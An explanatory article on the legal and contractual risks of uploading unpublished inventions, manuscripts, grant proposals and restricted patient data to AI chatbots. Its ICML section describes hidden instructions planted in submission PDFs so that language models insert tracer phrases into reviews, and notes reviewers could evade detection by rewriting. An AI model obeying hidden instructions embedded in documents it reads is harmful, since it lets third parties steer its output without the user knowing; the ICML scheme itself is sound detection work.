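The US grace period protects inventors who have publicly disclosed an invention, such as in a journal, against later publications by others. An inventor who has told only a chatbot probably gets no such protection. If a chemist types an unpublished compound into a chatbot in March and a rival independently publishes it in April, before the chemist files a patent application, the chemist cannot patent it unless the March prompt counts as a public disclosure.

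If the April publication instead came from a model that had learned the compound from the chemist's chat, the grace period should cover it, because the information came indirectly from the inventor. But the chemist would have to prove that the information came from the chat, and the provider holds the records. How the grace period applies to AI platforms is uncertain in practice, according to a 2026 article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles.

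In Europe, Article 55 would not help the chemist, who sent the prompt voluntarily and had agreed to the provider's terms. It might help if a thief copied the prompt and posted it online. The European Patent Office counts Article 55's six-month limit back from the actual European filing. A chemist who filed first in the US and up to a year later in Europe, as inventors often do, could therefore miss the limit, even though the US filing date counts for most other purposes.

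A challenger would first have to find out about the prompt. In US litigation this is fairly easy, since each side can demand documents from the other. According to National Law Review, companies accused of infringement are likely to ask what inventors typed into external systems. In Europe an opponent would have to prove that the chemist had made the compound available. The patent's owner would then have to prove any agreement to keep it secret.

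The chemist could have avoided these problems by filing a provisional application first. This is an inexpensive initial US filing that secures a date, and Notre Dame says it usually needs about two weeks to prepare and file one after approving an invention. Golan and colleagues recommend filing one before using AI to brainstorm. The early date covers only what the application describes, so if the chemist later uses the chatbot to find a better version of the compound, the university needs to file again.

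### What *Heppner* decided

Golan and colleagues also cite a criminal case, *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). Bradley Heppner, a company executive charged with fraud, used Claude in 2025 to write reports on how he might defend himself, and later shared them with his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 of these documents when it searched his home. His lawyers argued that the documents were covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers. Judge Rakoff ruled on 10 February 2026 that they were not, and issued a written opinion a week later. He believed he was the first judge in the country to decide the question.

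Judge Rakoff found that the chats were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer, Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use it, and the chats were not confidential. On confidentiality, he relied on Anthropic's privacy policy, which let the company collect prompts and answers, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. He used the February 2025 version, from a time when Anthropic trained on personal chats only with the user's permission, and did not ask whether Anthropic had trained on Heppner's. The company's right to disclose the chats seems to have mattered more than training, so opting out of training would probably not have saved the privilege.

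The *Heppner* ruling supports the argument that a provider owes its users no secrecy, but it doesn't show that a prompt is public. A client can lose privilege by telling one outsider, even if nobody else could find out. To invalidate a patent over an earlier disclosure, a challenger must show that the invention became available to the public. *Heppner* is also a decision of one federal trial court, which other courts need not follow. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that commentators overstated the ruling, because Judge Rakoff applied ordinary principles and did not hold that using AI automatically ends privilege.

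The case matters more directly to an inventor who pastes a patent attorney's letter into a personal chatbot account and asks for an explanation. Judge Rakoff wrote that even if some of what Heppner typed had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. A company trying to overturn the inventor's patent might therefore obtain the attorney's private view of its weaknesses.

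The judge in *Heppner* left open whether privilege could cover chats that a lawyer has directed, with Claude acting as the lawyer's agent. A university account may not protect privilege, since Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) suggests that the reasoning extends to some enterprise services. An inventor who doesn't understand the letter should ask the attorney.

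### Trade secrets

A company may keep a manufacturing process secret rather than patent it. US federal law protects the process as a trade secret if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. University researchers publish most of their own work, but they often handle a partner company's secrets.

In January 2026 a federal judge in the Northern District of California applied this test to chats with ChatGPT in *Trinidad v. OpenAI*. Rebecca Trinidad, who represented herself, claimed that OpenAI had stolen AI designs she had developed in ChatGPT. The judge held that the designs were not trade secrets because she had given them to a company with no obligation to keep them confidential. She argued that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of the output, but the judge said ownership was irrelevant if she had not kept the information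 secret, and that she had consented to the disclosure by accepting the terms.

Researchers should take the reasoning seriously but not treat it as settled. Trinidad's claim was weak. She had described no steps to protect her designs, the judge called her theory "highly improbable", and other courts had dismissed similar suits she had brought as frivolous. The judge did not have to consider a user who had opted out of training or a university with a confidentiality contract. Her appeal was pending in May.

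Golan and colleagues see the same logic in trade secret and patent law, since in both an owner may lose protection by sharing information with someone who need not keep it secret. But courts judge a trade secret claim by how carefully the owner behaved, and novelty by what the public could have learned. The chemist's March prompt could therefore end any trade secret in the compound and still leave it new enough to patent in June.

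A careless upload may not end trade secret protection for information that belongs to a partner company. If the company shows a lab its process under a non-disclosure agreement and a postdoc pastes it into a personal chatbot account, the company may well keep its trade secret, because it took measures to keep the process secret. It would also have a strong claim against the university.

### Contracts that forbid any disclosure

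Non-disclosure agreements typically forbid the recipient to share information with anyone the agreement does not allow, and sponsorship and collaboration agreements often contain similar clauses. Unless the contract allows sharing with the chatbot's provider, the upload is a breach. The company that supplied the information doesn't have to show that the provider trained on the text, that anyone read it or that the public could find it. The agreement and a copy of the chat may be enough to prove the breach.

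WNYLRC's *Can Use of AI Impact Ownership and Citations in Academic Work?*, a legal advice column for librarians, gives a deliberately extreme example. Three undergraduates on a sponsored study put raw data into a free AI tool and finish 20 hours of work in less than an hour. In the worst case, the sponsor demands its money back because the students shared the data without permission, and the lead researcher loses a patent years later because the upload counted as publication. The sponsor's demand is much easier to imagine than the lost patent, since it depends only on the terms of the sponsor's contract.

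A business account may not solve the problem either. The university's contract with OpenAI binds OpenAI, but the partner company never agreed to it. Researchers should ask the partner whether their agreement covers cloud AI services and have the answer written into it.

Export controls also limit the transfer of some technical information to other countries or foreign nationals. Volpe Koenig's *Patent danger in the age of free AI tools* lists both export violations and breach of confidentiality among the risks of putting an invention into a public AI tool.

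### Who owns the answers, and the worry over Prism

Ownership is separate from secrecy. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms leave users with whatever rights they had in their prompts and give them any rights the company has in the answers. Other people can receive similar answers, however, so owning an answer does not give a researcher exclusive use of the idea in it.

These terms apply only between the user and the provider. They don't change Notre Dame's requirement that researchers report their results to the IDEA Center, which alone decides whether to seek a patent. Under US law only a human can be an inventor, so if no human invented something, the provider has no patent right to transfer. National Law Review warns that inventorship becomes much harder to establish if the central idea came only from an AI system.

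Chat logs can then become evidence of whether the chemist had the idea before asking for help or the model suggested it. Poland adds that a log full of failed attempts to get a working version could help a challenger argue that the inventors had not worked out the invention when they filed.

Scientists' worries about ownership became more public in January 2026, when OpenAI released Prism, a free online editor for scientific papers with a built-in AI model. Earlier that month, the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had written that as AI entered fields such as drug discovery, licensing and intellectual property agreements would let OpenAI share in the value created. Some scientists feared that OpenAI would claim part of any discovery they wrote up in Prism.

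OpenAI's ordinary ownership terms don't give it such a share. The arrangements Friar described would need an agreement with the customer. A drug company, for example, might pay less at first in return for giving up part of its later income. Scientists whose universities or sponsors sign such deals should read them closely, but using a free editor doesn't amount to signing one.

Prism poses a more practical problem for inventors because the editor holds the whole manuscript, including the methods section that describes how to make the invention, while a chat may contain only one paragraph. If a court ever decides that sending text to a consumer service makes it public, a complete draft would be the easiest text to use against its author. A group that hopes for a European patent should therefore file before it starts writing in Prism.

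## Reviewers who upload manuscripts and grant proposals

Authors who submit a paper or grant proposal cannot control whether it is put into a chatbot, because the journal or funder sends it to several experts, any of whom could paste it into one. A chemist who has never used a chatbot may still have an unpublished synthesis stored in a reviewer's ChatGPT history. The reviewer's account and privacy settings determine what the provider may do with the text.

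Authors are unlikely to find out that a reviewer has uploaded their work. Journals usually hide reviewers' names from authors, and a provider cannot easily tell whether the person uploading a file wrote it. Some journals and conferences remove authors' names before review, so the provider may receive a paper that doesn't identify its authors.

Reviewers often work on the same problems as the authors they judge, which creates a further risk. If a reviewer uploads a rival's manuscript to a chatbot with memory across sessions, the chatbot could draw on it months later when the reviewer asks for research ideas, and the reviewer might not realise where the suggestion came from. This could happen even if the provider never leaked the manuscript or trained a model on it, though nobody seems to have documented a case.

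### What a reviewer promises

Reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, sign a confidentiality agreement before each meeting. According to the American Educational Research Association's *NIH Prohibits Use of Generative AI in Peer Review Process*, a 2021 notice already barred them from discussing applications with "any other individual", including members of their own lab. A reviewer might have argued that a chatbot is not an individual, but NIH ruled out that argument in June 2023 by extending the agreement to cover AI tools.

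The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of US science, has its reviewers sign a pledge on Form 1230P. They also count as temporary government employees, so they are subject to the same disclosure laws as NSF staff. A journal might not ask for a signature. When reviewers accept an invitation from the physics publisher IOP Publishing, they agree not to share the manuscript with any third party, "including GenAI tools", according to the publisher's *Generative AI (including ChatGPT)*.

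### Funders' rules

NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bars reviewers from using language models to analyse applications or write critiques. It also bars them from uploading "content or original concepts" to online AI tools, so entering a paraphrase of an applicant's idea breaks the rule too. NIH's reason is that nobody can guarantee where such tools send or save data, or who will see it. NIH may make exceptions for software that a reviewer needs because of a disability. It repeated the ban in July 2025 in *Apply Responsibly* (2025), which allows applicants limited use of AI.

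NSF lets reviewers upload proposals only to tools it has approved. Its *Notice to Research Community* (2023) treats anything uploaded to a tool outside NSF's firewall as "entering the public domain" and calls the upload a public disclosure. If a patent court agreed, a reviewer could destroy an applicant's patent rights without the applicant knowing, but courts probably would not count a private chat as public. NSF's stronger argument is practical, since it cannot keep its promise to protect a proposal once another company holds it.

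Australia's rules came after applicants to the Australian Research Council suspected in mid-2023 that some assessors had written their reports with ChatGPT. One report still contained the words "regenerate response", the label of a button under ChatGPT's answers, according to Times Higher Education's *Australian funder bars grant reviewers using ChatGPT*. On 30 June the council issued a reminder to assessors of their duties, *Confidentiality obligations of assessors* (2023). The account ARC_Tracker, which had drawn attention to the problem, objected that none of the council's policies explicitly covered AI text generators, according to iTnews' *ChatGPT used in peer reviews of Australian Research Council grant applications*. A week later the council banned assessors from using generative AI and said it would remove any assessment it suspected of breaking the ban.

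The Australian Research Council relaxed this ban in April 2026. Its *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the ARC's grants programs* (2026) allows assessors to use AI to correct the grammar, spelling, formatting and readability of reports they have drafted. Putting any application material, including ideas, into a public tool such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude remains a "serious breach of confidentiality".

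These two rules are hard to follow together. A good assessment usually begins by describing the project, so an assessor who pastes the whole draft into a chatbot to fix its grammar also discloses the applicant's idea. To comply, the assessor would have to remove the description first, which few people in a hurry will think to do.

### Publishers' rules

Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, allows reviewers to polish a report only in a private tool, meaning one that does not train on the text, share it, or keep it longer than the service needs. Panda (2026), in *Using AI in peer review with confidence*, adds that the report must contain no confidential manuscript content when reviewers enter it into the tool. Reviewers may not upload any part of the manuscript, even to a private tool, because Elsevier regards that as sharing unpublished research with a third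 party.

AAS Journals' *Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Refereeing*, which cover leading astronomy journals, are more permissive. Referees may not use any model that might train on uploads, but they may use other models for tasks such as checking an author's source code if they declare it. They may not have a model summarise a paper that they have not read in full.

| Organisation | Manuscript or proposal in an AI tool | AI help with the report's wording | Rule as of |
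|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Forbidden | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for disability | June 2023, repeated July 2025 |
| NSF | Forbidden in tools NSF has not approved | Forbidden in tools NSF has not approved | December 2023 |
| Australian Research Council | Forbidden | Allowed | April 2026 |
| Elsevier | Forbidden, even in private tools | Allowed in private tools, with disclosure | June 2026 |
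| IOP Publishing | Forbidden | Allowed, with disclosure | After September 2025 |
| AAS Journals | Allowed in tools that do not train on uploads | Allowed, with disclosure | September 2026 |

Publishers revise these rules often. IOP Publishing still allowed no AI in peer review in September 2025. In *AI use by peer reviewers*, Springer Nature asked reviewers not to upload manuscripts while it explored safe tools, which implies that it saw the ban as temporary. On 2 December 2026, Routledge (2026) announced changes at PLOS in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*.

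### How ICML caught 506 reviewers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) enforced its rules more publicly than any funder. For 2026 it offered two policies. Policy A prohibited language models at every stage of reviewing. Policy B let reviewers put a paper into a "privacy-compliant" model and ask it to explain concepts, find related work and polish the final review, but not to summarise the paper, judge it or write the review.

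Authors chose whether to require Policy A or allow Policy B, and reviewers stated their preference. ICML then matched papers with reviewers, assigning Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or accepted either. Anyone whose own paper required Policy A had to be willing to review under it. Authors also had to nominate someone from each paper's author list as a reviewer.

To detect breaches, the organisers hid instructions in the PDF of every submission that a language model would read but a person would not see. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that they drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 and told any model to include both in its review. The list allows about 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer writing unaided would almost never use the right two by chance. A person then checked every flagged review, in case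 the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

ICML's organisers found and deleted 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model. Of these reviewers, 51 had broken the rule in more than half their reviews, so the organisers deleted all their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool. ICML also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the author nominated to review on the paper's behalf had broken the rule. Most machine-learning papers have several authors, so many of the people who lost a submission had probably done nothing wrong.

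Agarwal and colleagues estimate a 0.0001 chance that even one review in the whole conference was wrongly flagged. Missed cases are a much bigger source of error. Most models followed the hidden instructions over 80% of the time in tests, but a reviewer could avoid detection by rewriting the answer, and the trick was publicly known for almost the whole review period.

The number matters more for confidentiality than ICML's description suggests. The hidden phrases could reach a review only if a model had processed the submission's text, so the 795 reviews are good evidence of 795 uploads by people who had promised not to make any. The true number must be higher. ICML did not establish which accounts the reviewers used. In its announcement, it described help for the area chairs, who had to find replacement reviewers, but did not mention telling authors that a reviewer had uploaded their paper.

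By contrast, ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, allowed reviewers to use language models in 2026 if they disclosed that use and took responsibility for the output.

### How many reviewers upload the full text

Surveys suggest that reviewers commonly use AI but less often give it a whole paper. In *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025), the publisher Frontiers reports that 53% of reviewers used AI tools, based on a survey of 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025. Frontiers promotes AI in publishing and has some interest in reporting a high figure.

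IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025) reports a more detailed survey from that August, in which 113 of 348 respondents (32%) said they had used AI in reviewing.

| How they used AI (several answers allowed) | People | Share of all 348 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the flow and grammar of a finished review | 73 | 21% |
| Digesting or summarising the article | 46 | 13% |
| Translating a review into English | 30 | 9% |
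| Expanding a short review or a list of points | 15 | 4% |
| Uploading part of the article and asking for a review | 6 | 2% |
| Uploading the full article and asking for a review | 6 | 2% |

Only 2% admitted to uploading the full text for a review, but some of the 46 who wanted a summary must have uploaded the whole paper too. The share who uploaded a complete manuscript for either purpose is therefore between 2% and 15%. IOP Publishing invited 30,570 people to take the survey and barely 1% replied, which seriously weakens the results. Reviewers who had broken the rules had good reason to ignore the invitation, and people with strong feelings about AI had good reason to answer. Usage records suggest a higher figure among enthusiasts. 许 reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study had assessed manuscripts with ChatGPT.

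In the same survey, 57% said they would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write a report on a paper they had co-authored. IOP Publishing concluded that researchers may be more comfortable using AI on other people's work than having others use it on theirs.

### Overloaded reviewers and the promise to authors

People who want to allow AI in reviewing point first to reviewers' workload. Verma (2026) writes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. Most reviewers are unpaid, and many are graduate students or postdocs. ARC_Tracker told iTnews that Australian grant proposals could be more than 100 pages long and that universities often gave assessors no time to read them.

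AI reviews may also be better. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. In 2023, Jake Michaelson, a geneticist at the University of Iowa, called the NIH ban a "technophobic retreat", according to STM Publishing News' *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review*. He said he would rather have ChatGPT than a lazy human review his proposals.

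Bans also have a practical drawback, because some reviewers break them. IOP Publishing's reviewers reported this use of AI while the publisher allowed none. People who break a ban will use whatever account they have open, often a personal one, and can't easily ask the editor which tool is safest. Naming approved tools would steer at least some of them away from accounts that permit training.

None of this gives an individual reviewer the right to upload a paper. The author sent it to the journal on the understanding that reviewers would keep it confidential, and only the author can release them from that. If AI gives good reviews, authors can get one themselves before submitting. Journals can reasonably respond to overload by changing the terms for future submissions, but overload is a poor excuse for breaking terms an author has already relied on.

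ICML's approach of asking authors first is the best compromise so far. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes surveys of past reviewers. About half said that, as authors, they would require Policy A, while about 40% said that losing AI help with writing would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing. The surveys were small, with 150 and 74 replies, but they suggest that any single rule would have gone against the wishes of a large group. The breaches show that reviewers do not always respect authors' choices.

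Organisers can also run the AI themselves. The organisers of AAAI's 2026 conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, so authors could see that a model had processed their paper. The organisers chose the tool, rather than thousands of separate reviewers. Laura Feetham-Walker of IOP Publishing recommends building such tools into journals' review systems (Holst, 2025, *Reviewers increasingly divided on the use of generative AI in peer review*). Elsevier is already developing them for its reviewers.

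### Whether a business account or a local model is enough

A business account addresses the concern about training, but the provider still receives a copy of the paper and usually stores it for a time, so the paper is no longer shared only among the author, the journal and the reviewer. The contract protects the reviewer's university, which may employ the author's closest competitors. The author has no contract with either the university or the provider.

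ICML's definition of "privacy-compliant" is even looser. It includes personal subscriptions whose users have opted out of training, even if the paper stays in the account until the reviewer deletes the chat. Agarwal and colleagues admit that the definition oversimplifies and that they cannot realistically enforce it.

Running an open-weight model entirely on the reviewer's own computer removes almost all of the confidentiality risk. The paper stays on that computer, provided the software does not send text elsewhere. Scientists made this point to NIH in 2023. A model on a shared university server is less private because the server's administrators may be able to read the logs.

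Even so, most of the rules forbid using a local model. NIH's ban on using language models to analyse applications and ICML's Policy A both apply wherever the model runs. Elsevier's stated reason for its rule is that an upload shares the paper with a third party. A model on the reviewer's own laptop doesn't do that, but the rule makes no exception for one. These organisations also want the reviewer's own judgement, and a local model can replace that as easily as ChatGPT can. A reviewer who wants to use one should ask the editor first, just as NIH requires reviewers to tell its officials about accessibility software before using it.

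## Patient records and other restricted research data

A reviewer who uploads a manuscript to a chatbot breaks a promise to its authors, but uploading a hospital record or an interview may also break a contract and a privacy law, even if the researcher removes the person's name first.

### PhysioNet's rules for the MIMIC records

PhysioNet, a data archive run by researchers at MIT, distributes MIMIC, a large collection of patient records from a Boston hospital. Many groups use the doctors' notes in MIMIC to test how well language models read medical text. According to MIMIC's website, researchers must take a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement before getting access.

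MIMIC's curators have removed patients' names, but they still restrict the records because so much detail about each person's care remains. Each researcher promises PhysioNet not to try to identify anyone, not to share access, and to report any passage that might identify a patient. PhysioNet probably requires the last promise because some identifying details may remain. A chatbot provider's staff have not taken the course or signed the agreement that PhysioNet requires for access.

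PhysioNet's first notice on the subject, *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), told researchers that the data use agreement prohibits putting the data into ChatGPT or sending it through OpenAI's API. It suggested four other services. Users of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service had to fill in a form opting out of human review, partly on the ground that their agreement gave them no right to let Microsoft check the data for abuse. Amazon's Bedrock kept customers' fine-tuning data out of the shared model. Google did not train on prompts sent to Gemini through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. Anthropic, according to PhysioNet, did not train on prompts to Claude by default or have people routinely review them.

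PhysioNet's notice is dated 18 April 2023, but it mentions Gemini, which Google did not release until that December, so PhysioNet must have revised it later. Its entry for Claude went out of date when Anthropic announced new consumer terms in August 2025. A researcher who relied on the old notice and used a personal account could have allowed Anthropic to train on patients' notes.

Four weeks after Anthropic's announcement, PhysioNet published a new notice, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), which names no acceptable service. PhysioNet did not say why, but it warns that providers may change their policies without notice. The document was still its latest on the subject in November 2026. PhysioNet requires that no outside language-model service store MIMIC data, and it strongly recommends running a model locally. Researchers who use a cloud service must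 verify that the provider stores nothing, does not train on the data and has nobody review it. If they can't, PhysioNet tells them not to use the service.

Personal accounts, ChatGPT Edu and standard API accounts all fail this test under their ordinary terms because the provider stores what users send, even with training switched off. An API account with zero data retention can pass, though not always with Anthropic's strongest models. PhysioNet cautions that even services claiming zero retention may log or cache data, and the Dragos experiment later showed the caution was justified.

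PhysioNet is slightly inconsistent on this point. It says the agreement explicitly prohibits researchers from sending data through APIs, then explains which settings they need if they do. The agreement itself mentions only sharing access with "anyone else". PhysioNet apparently treats a service that stores nothing and lets nobody read the text as rented computing equipment rather than a recipient of the data. This reading is sensible, but a lab that relies on it should ask PhysioNet to confirm it in writing.

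### Consent, contracts, HIPAA and GDPR

Study participants sign a consent form explaining who will see their data, and an ethics committee approves the plan for handling it. In the US, a federal regulation called the Common Rule governs both. If the form promised that only the research team would see an interview, sending it to OpenAI breaks that promise, even if the university has a good contract with the company. The team can ask the committee to amend the plan and can name the AI service on new consent forms, but it may also need new consent from people who have already signed.

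A data use agreement can apply where privacy law does not, because the supplier can restrict records that the law no longer counts as identifiable. A university often signs on behalf of its researchers, so one student who uploads the records to a chatbot can put the whole institution in breach.

The US health privacy law HIPAA covers hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patients' information for them. *From Algorithm to Exam Room*, an article on AI in health care, explains that a software company becomes a hospital's "business associate" when it receives identifiable records to do work for the hospital, and the two then need a contract. Without that contract, pasting an identifiable patient note into a chatbot breaks the law even if the provider stores nothing.

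The contract can also make an upload acceptable. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *AI and Generative Technology Use at CUIMC* allows identifiable patient information only in approved tools, and lists the university's ChatGPT Education workspace among the tools for clinicians. A doctor there may therefore be able to enter an identifiable patient note into that workspace even though a de-identified MIMIC note would be off limits, because the hospital's contract and PhysioNet's agreement set different conditions.

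HIPAA stops applying once a hospital de-identifies a record. To do this, the hospital can have an expert confirm that the risk of identification is very small. Or it can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, towns and full dates, provided it does not know that the remaining information could identify the patient.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person whom someone could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. If a sociologist replaces the names in transcripts with codes but keeps the list that links them, the transcripts are still personal data for the sociologist's university. But in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data need not count as personal for a recipient who cannot reasonably work out whose it is.

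Under GDPR, the university needs a legal basis for using the data and must meet a further condition for health data. For a public university, the legal basis is often a task in the public interest. A company that handles the data only on the university's instructions is a "processor", and the university must have a contract with it. A business account can include this contract. If a researcher uses a personal account, the university has handed the data to a separate organisation and needs a legal basis for doing that too.

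Sending personal data outside Europe requires a further safeguard, usually a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately or a set of standard contract clauses. The US restricts transfers as well. According to PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026), the archive has blocked users in countries including China and Russia from some datasets since July 2025, to comply with a Justice Department rule on bulk sensitive data. A lab that sent thousands of American patients' records to a Chinese company's API might break the same rule. The lab might not know where the records had gone, as with the requests that Novita misrouted to MiniMax.

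More than one of these rules can apply to a single prompt. The online guide *Data Access and Governance* describes a researcher who sends clinical notes, trainee evaluations and administrative emails through one API and considers this compliant because no rule forbids sending any one of them. Combining the files may also let a reader identify people who could not be identified from any one file.

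### A clinical note without a name

Suppose a hospital removes a patient's name from a note, but the note still describes a 47-year-old woman from a town of 20,000, admitted on 3 March 2026 with a disease that affects one person in 50,000. On average, a town that size has 0.4 people with the disease, so she is probably the only one there, and her neighbours may well know she has it.

The table below shows the effect of a researcher's successive edits. The calculations assume that the disease is equally common in both sexes and at every age, that one person in 80 is 47, and that one in eight is in their forties.

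| Edit, added to those above | Other people likely to fit | What the analysis loses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the name | Almost none (0.0025) | Nothing |
| Replace the town with a region of 5 million people | 0.6 | Distance to hospital, and local causes such as a polluted river |
| Replace "47" with "in her forties" | 6 | Effects that begin at a particular age |
| Replace the date with the year | 6, and a neighbour who remembers the date can no longer pick her out | Seasons, and the time between events |
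| Replace the disease with a group of diseases affecting one person in 1,000 | 300 | Any study of the disease itself |

Removing the town from the note is not enough, because the woman would probably still be the only person in the region who fitted the description. Yet a hospital could keep her exact age, her diagnosis, the year and her state under HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers. A hospital that noticed she could still be identified would have to do more, but one that only checked the list might release the note as de-identified. This risk is the main reason to keep such records under a contract.

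Some ways of de-identifying patient records lose less useful information than others. The curators of MIMIC, a database of hospital records, shift all of a patient's dates by the same random amount. This preserves the time between a dose and a reaction, but researchers can no longer compare patients by calendar date, for example before and after the hospital adopted a new drug.

Account details can also reveal information that a researcher removed from a note, such as the patient's region. If the researcher signs in with a hospital email address, the provider can guess the region from the hospital's location.

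Interview transcripts are harder to anonymize because people identify themselves in unpredictable ways. A participant might mention running the only bakery on an island. A study of back pain can omit that detail, but a study of island businesses would need it. Researchers can send the chatbot only the passages their question requires, or process the full transcript with an open-weight model on their own computer.

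The chance that someone will recognise a person also grows as searching gets easier. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) told NIH that the risk depends on context, on what other data someone can link to the record and on their analytical tools. A capable AI agent could compare a note with obituaries, fundraising pages and local news far more cheaply than a person could. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, therefore urged data holders to reassess the risk as models improve.

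### NIH's genomic data and the models trained on it

Removing the name from a genome protects the person even less than removing it from a clinical note, because DNA can identify someone if another sample from that person or a relative is available. NIH keeps much human genomic data under controlled access, approving named users for a stated project.

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, issued on 28 March 2025, states that researchers who enter such data into public AI tools break their agreement not to pass it on. NIH gives "third party tools" as an example of public tools, a category that could include a university's ChatGPT workspace. In that case, a researcher would need to have named the provider in the data request or obtained NIH's written approval to use it.

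NIH also treats a generative model trained on the data, including its parameters, as a derivative of the data. An approved lab may train one if NIH has approved that use, but may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users. The lab may not keep the model when the project closes, though it can ask to renew the project.

The memorisation experiments support this caution, because training a model on a few thousand genomes resembles the small fine-tuning runs in which models learned planted codes. But the rule also makes published results harder to check, because nobody can rerun a model that its makers had to delete.

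NIH presented these limits as temporary. In May 2025 it asked for ideas on preventing models from leaking data (*Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). That December it proposed common requirements for protecting research participants' data (NIH, 2025). According to CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance, the draft would generally require controlled access for personal health data, precise locations and images of the face or head, as well as genomic data. Institutions would have to protect such data even if they never deposited it in an archive.

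### UK Biobank

UK Biobank holds health and genetic data from 500,000 volunteers. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* forbids researchers from feeding records of individual participants, directly or indirectly, into a publicly available generative model. The ban covers posting them on a searchable site such as GitHub, where an AI company might collect them. The policy does not make clear whether a university's private workspace counts as publicly available, and researchers are legally responsible for complying, so they should ask before using one.

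UK Biobank is more lenient than NIH about models that researchers train themselves. Researchers may share a model unless they judge that it could reproduce participants' records or generate equivalent ones. Other archives give researchers less discretion. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tell researchers to treat such models as sensitive and to share them only through PhysioNet, under the original agreement. UK LLC, another British research data service, lets no AI model leave its secure environment.

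UK Biobank's own oversight committee has since cast doubt on the lenient approach. In a report published in June (UK Biobank, 2026), the committee saw "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a trained model to reproduce participants' records. It also asked for a statistical study of whether the newest AI models could identify participants from unusual details such as a rare disease or a remote postcode. As far as UK Biobank knows, nobody has yet identified a participant without that person's cooperation.

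The committee was investigating a breach in which sellers offered de-identified UK Biobank records on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace, in April 2026. Chatbots were not involved. In one case, a postgraduate had used a colleague's login to export the records. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought any. It banned the institutions involved and closed its research platform. It had relied on researchers to obey a contract and had no system for checking what data they exported.

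Chatbots expose the same weakness, because a researcher can paste a downloaded table into ChatGPT in seconds and UK Biobank would probably never know. About 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data before the rules tightened in 2024, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted theirs. Any checks UK Biobank adds now will not cover those copies. The new controls should help protect data on the platform. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced that the platform would reopen without downloads at first, then check everything researchers take out. By December, the platform was reopening in stages, according to the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026).

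### Records that staff put into AI tools

Weill Cornell Medicine, Cornell University's medical school, reported that staff had entered patients' information into unapproved AI tools between 10 and 20 June 2026. The school discovered this on 6 September, suspended the related research and requested deletion of the data, according to 商傳媒's *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機* (2026), which summarises a report in The HIPAA Journal. The records had no names but included medical record numbers, the dates and times of scans, and diagnoses. HIPAA lists medical record numbers as identifiers, so removing the names did not de-identify the records.

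The best-documented government case is in Australia. In March 2025, a temporary employee of the NSW Reconstruction Authority, a state agency that helps flood-hit households, uploaded a spreadsheet with more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. The agency's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* says 2,031 people were affected and there is no evidence that the data is online or that a third party has seen it. However, the agency's public register lists the period the information was available as "Ongoing".

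| Organisation | Date | People affected | Information | Regulator's published finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weill Cornell Medicine, New York | June 2026 | Not reported | Record numbers, scan dates, diagnoses | None found |
| Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, Baltimore | 2026 | 3,182 | Names, record numbers, medication | None found |
| Two state mental health facilities, Washington State | Reported November 2026 | 16 | Includes names, diagnoses and medication | None found |
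| NSW Reconstruction Authority, Australia | March 2025 | 2,031 | Names, addresses, birth dates, health information | None found |

Diaz (2026) reports the Baltimore figure in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*. The hospital belongs to a university health system, but nothing in the reports suggests that the employee was doing research.

The Information and Privacy Commission NSW declined to comment on the details of the NSW Reconstruction Authority breach. It explained in its *Statement relating to the NSW Reconstruction Authority data breach* (2025) that agencies investigate such incidents themselves. Its commissioner, Sonia Minutillo, said that people must never enter this kind of information into public platforms.

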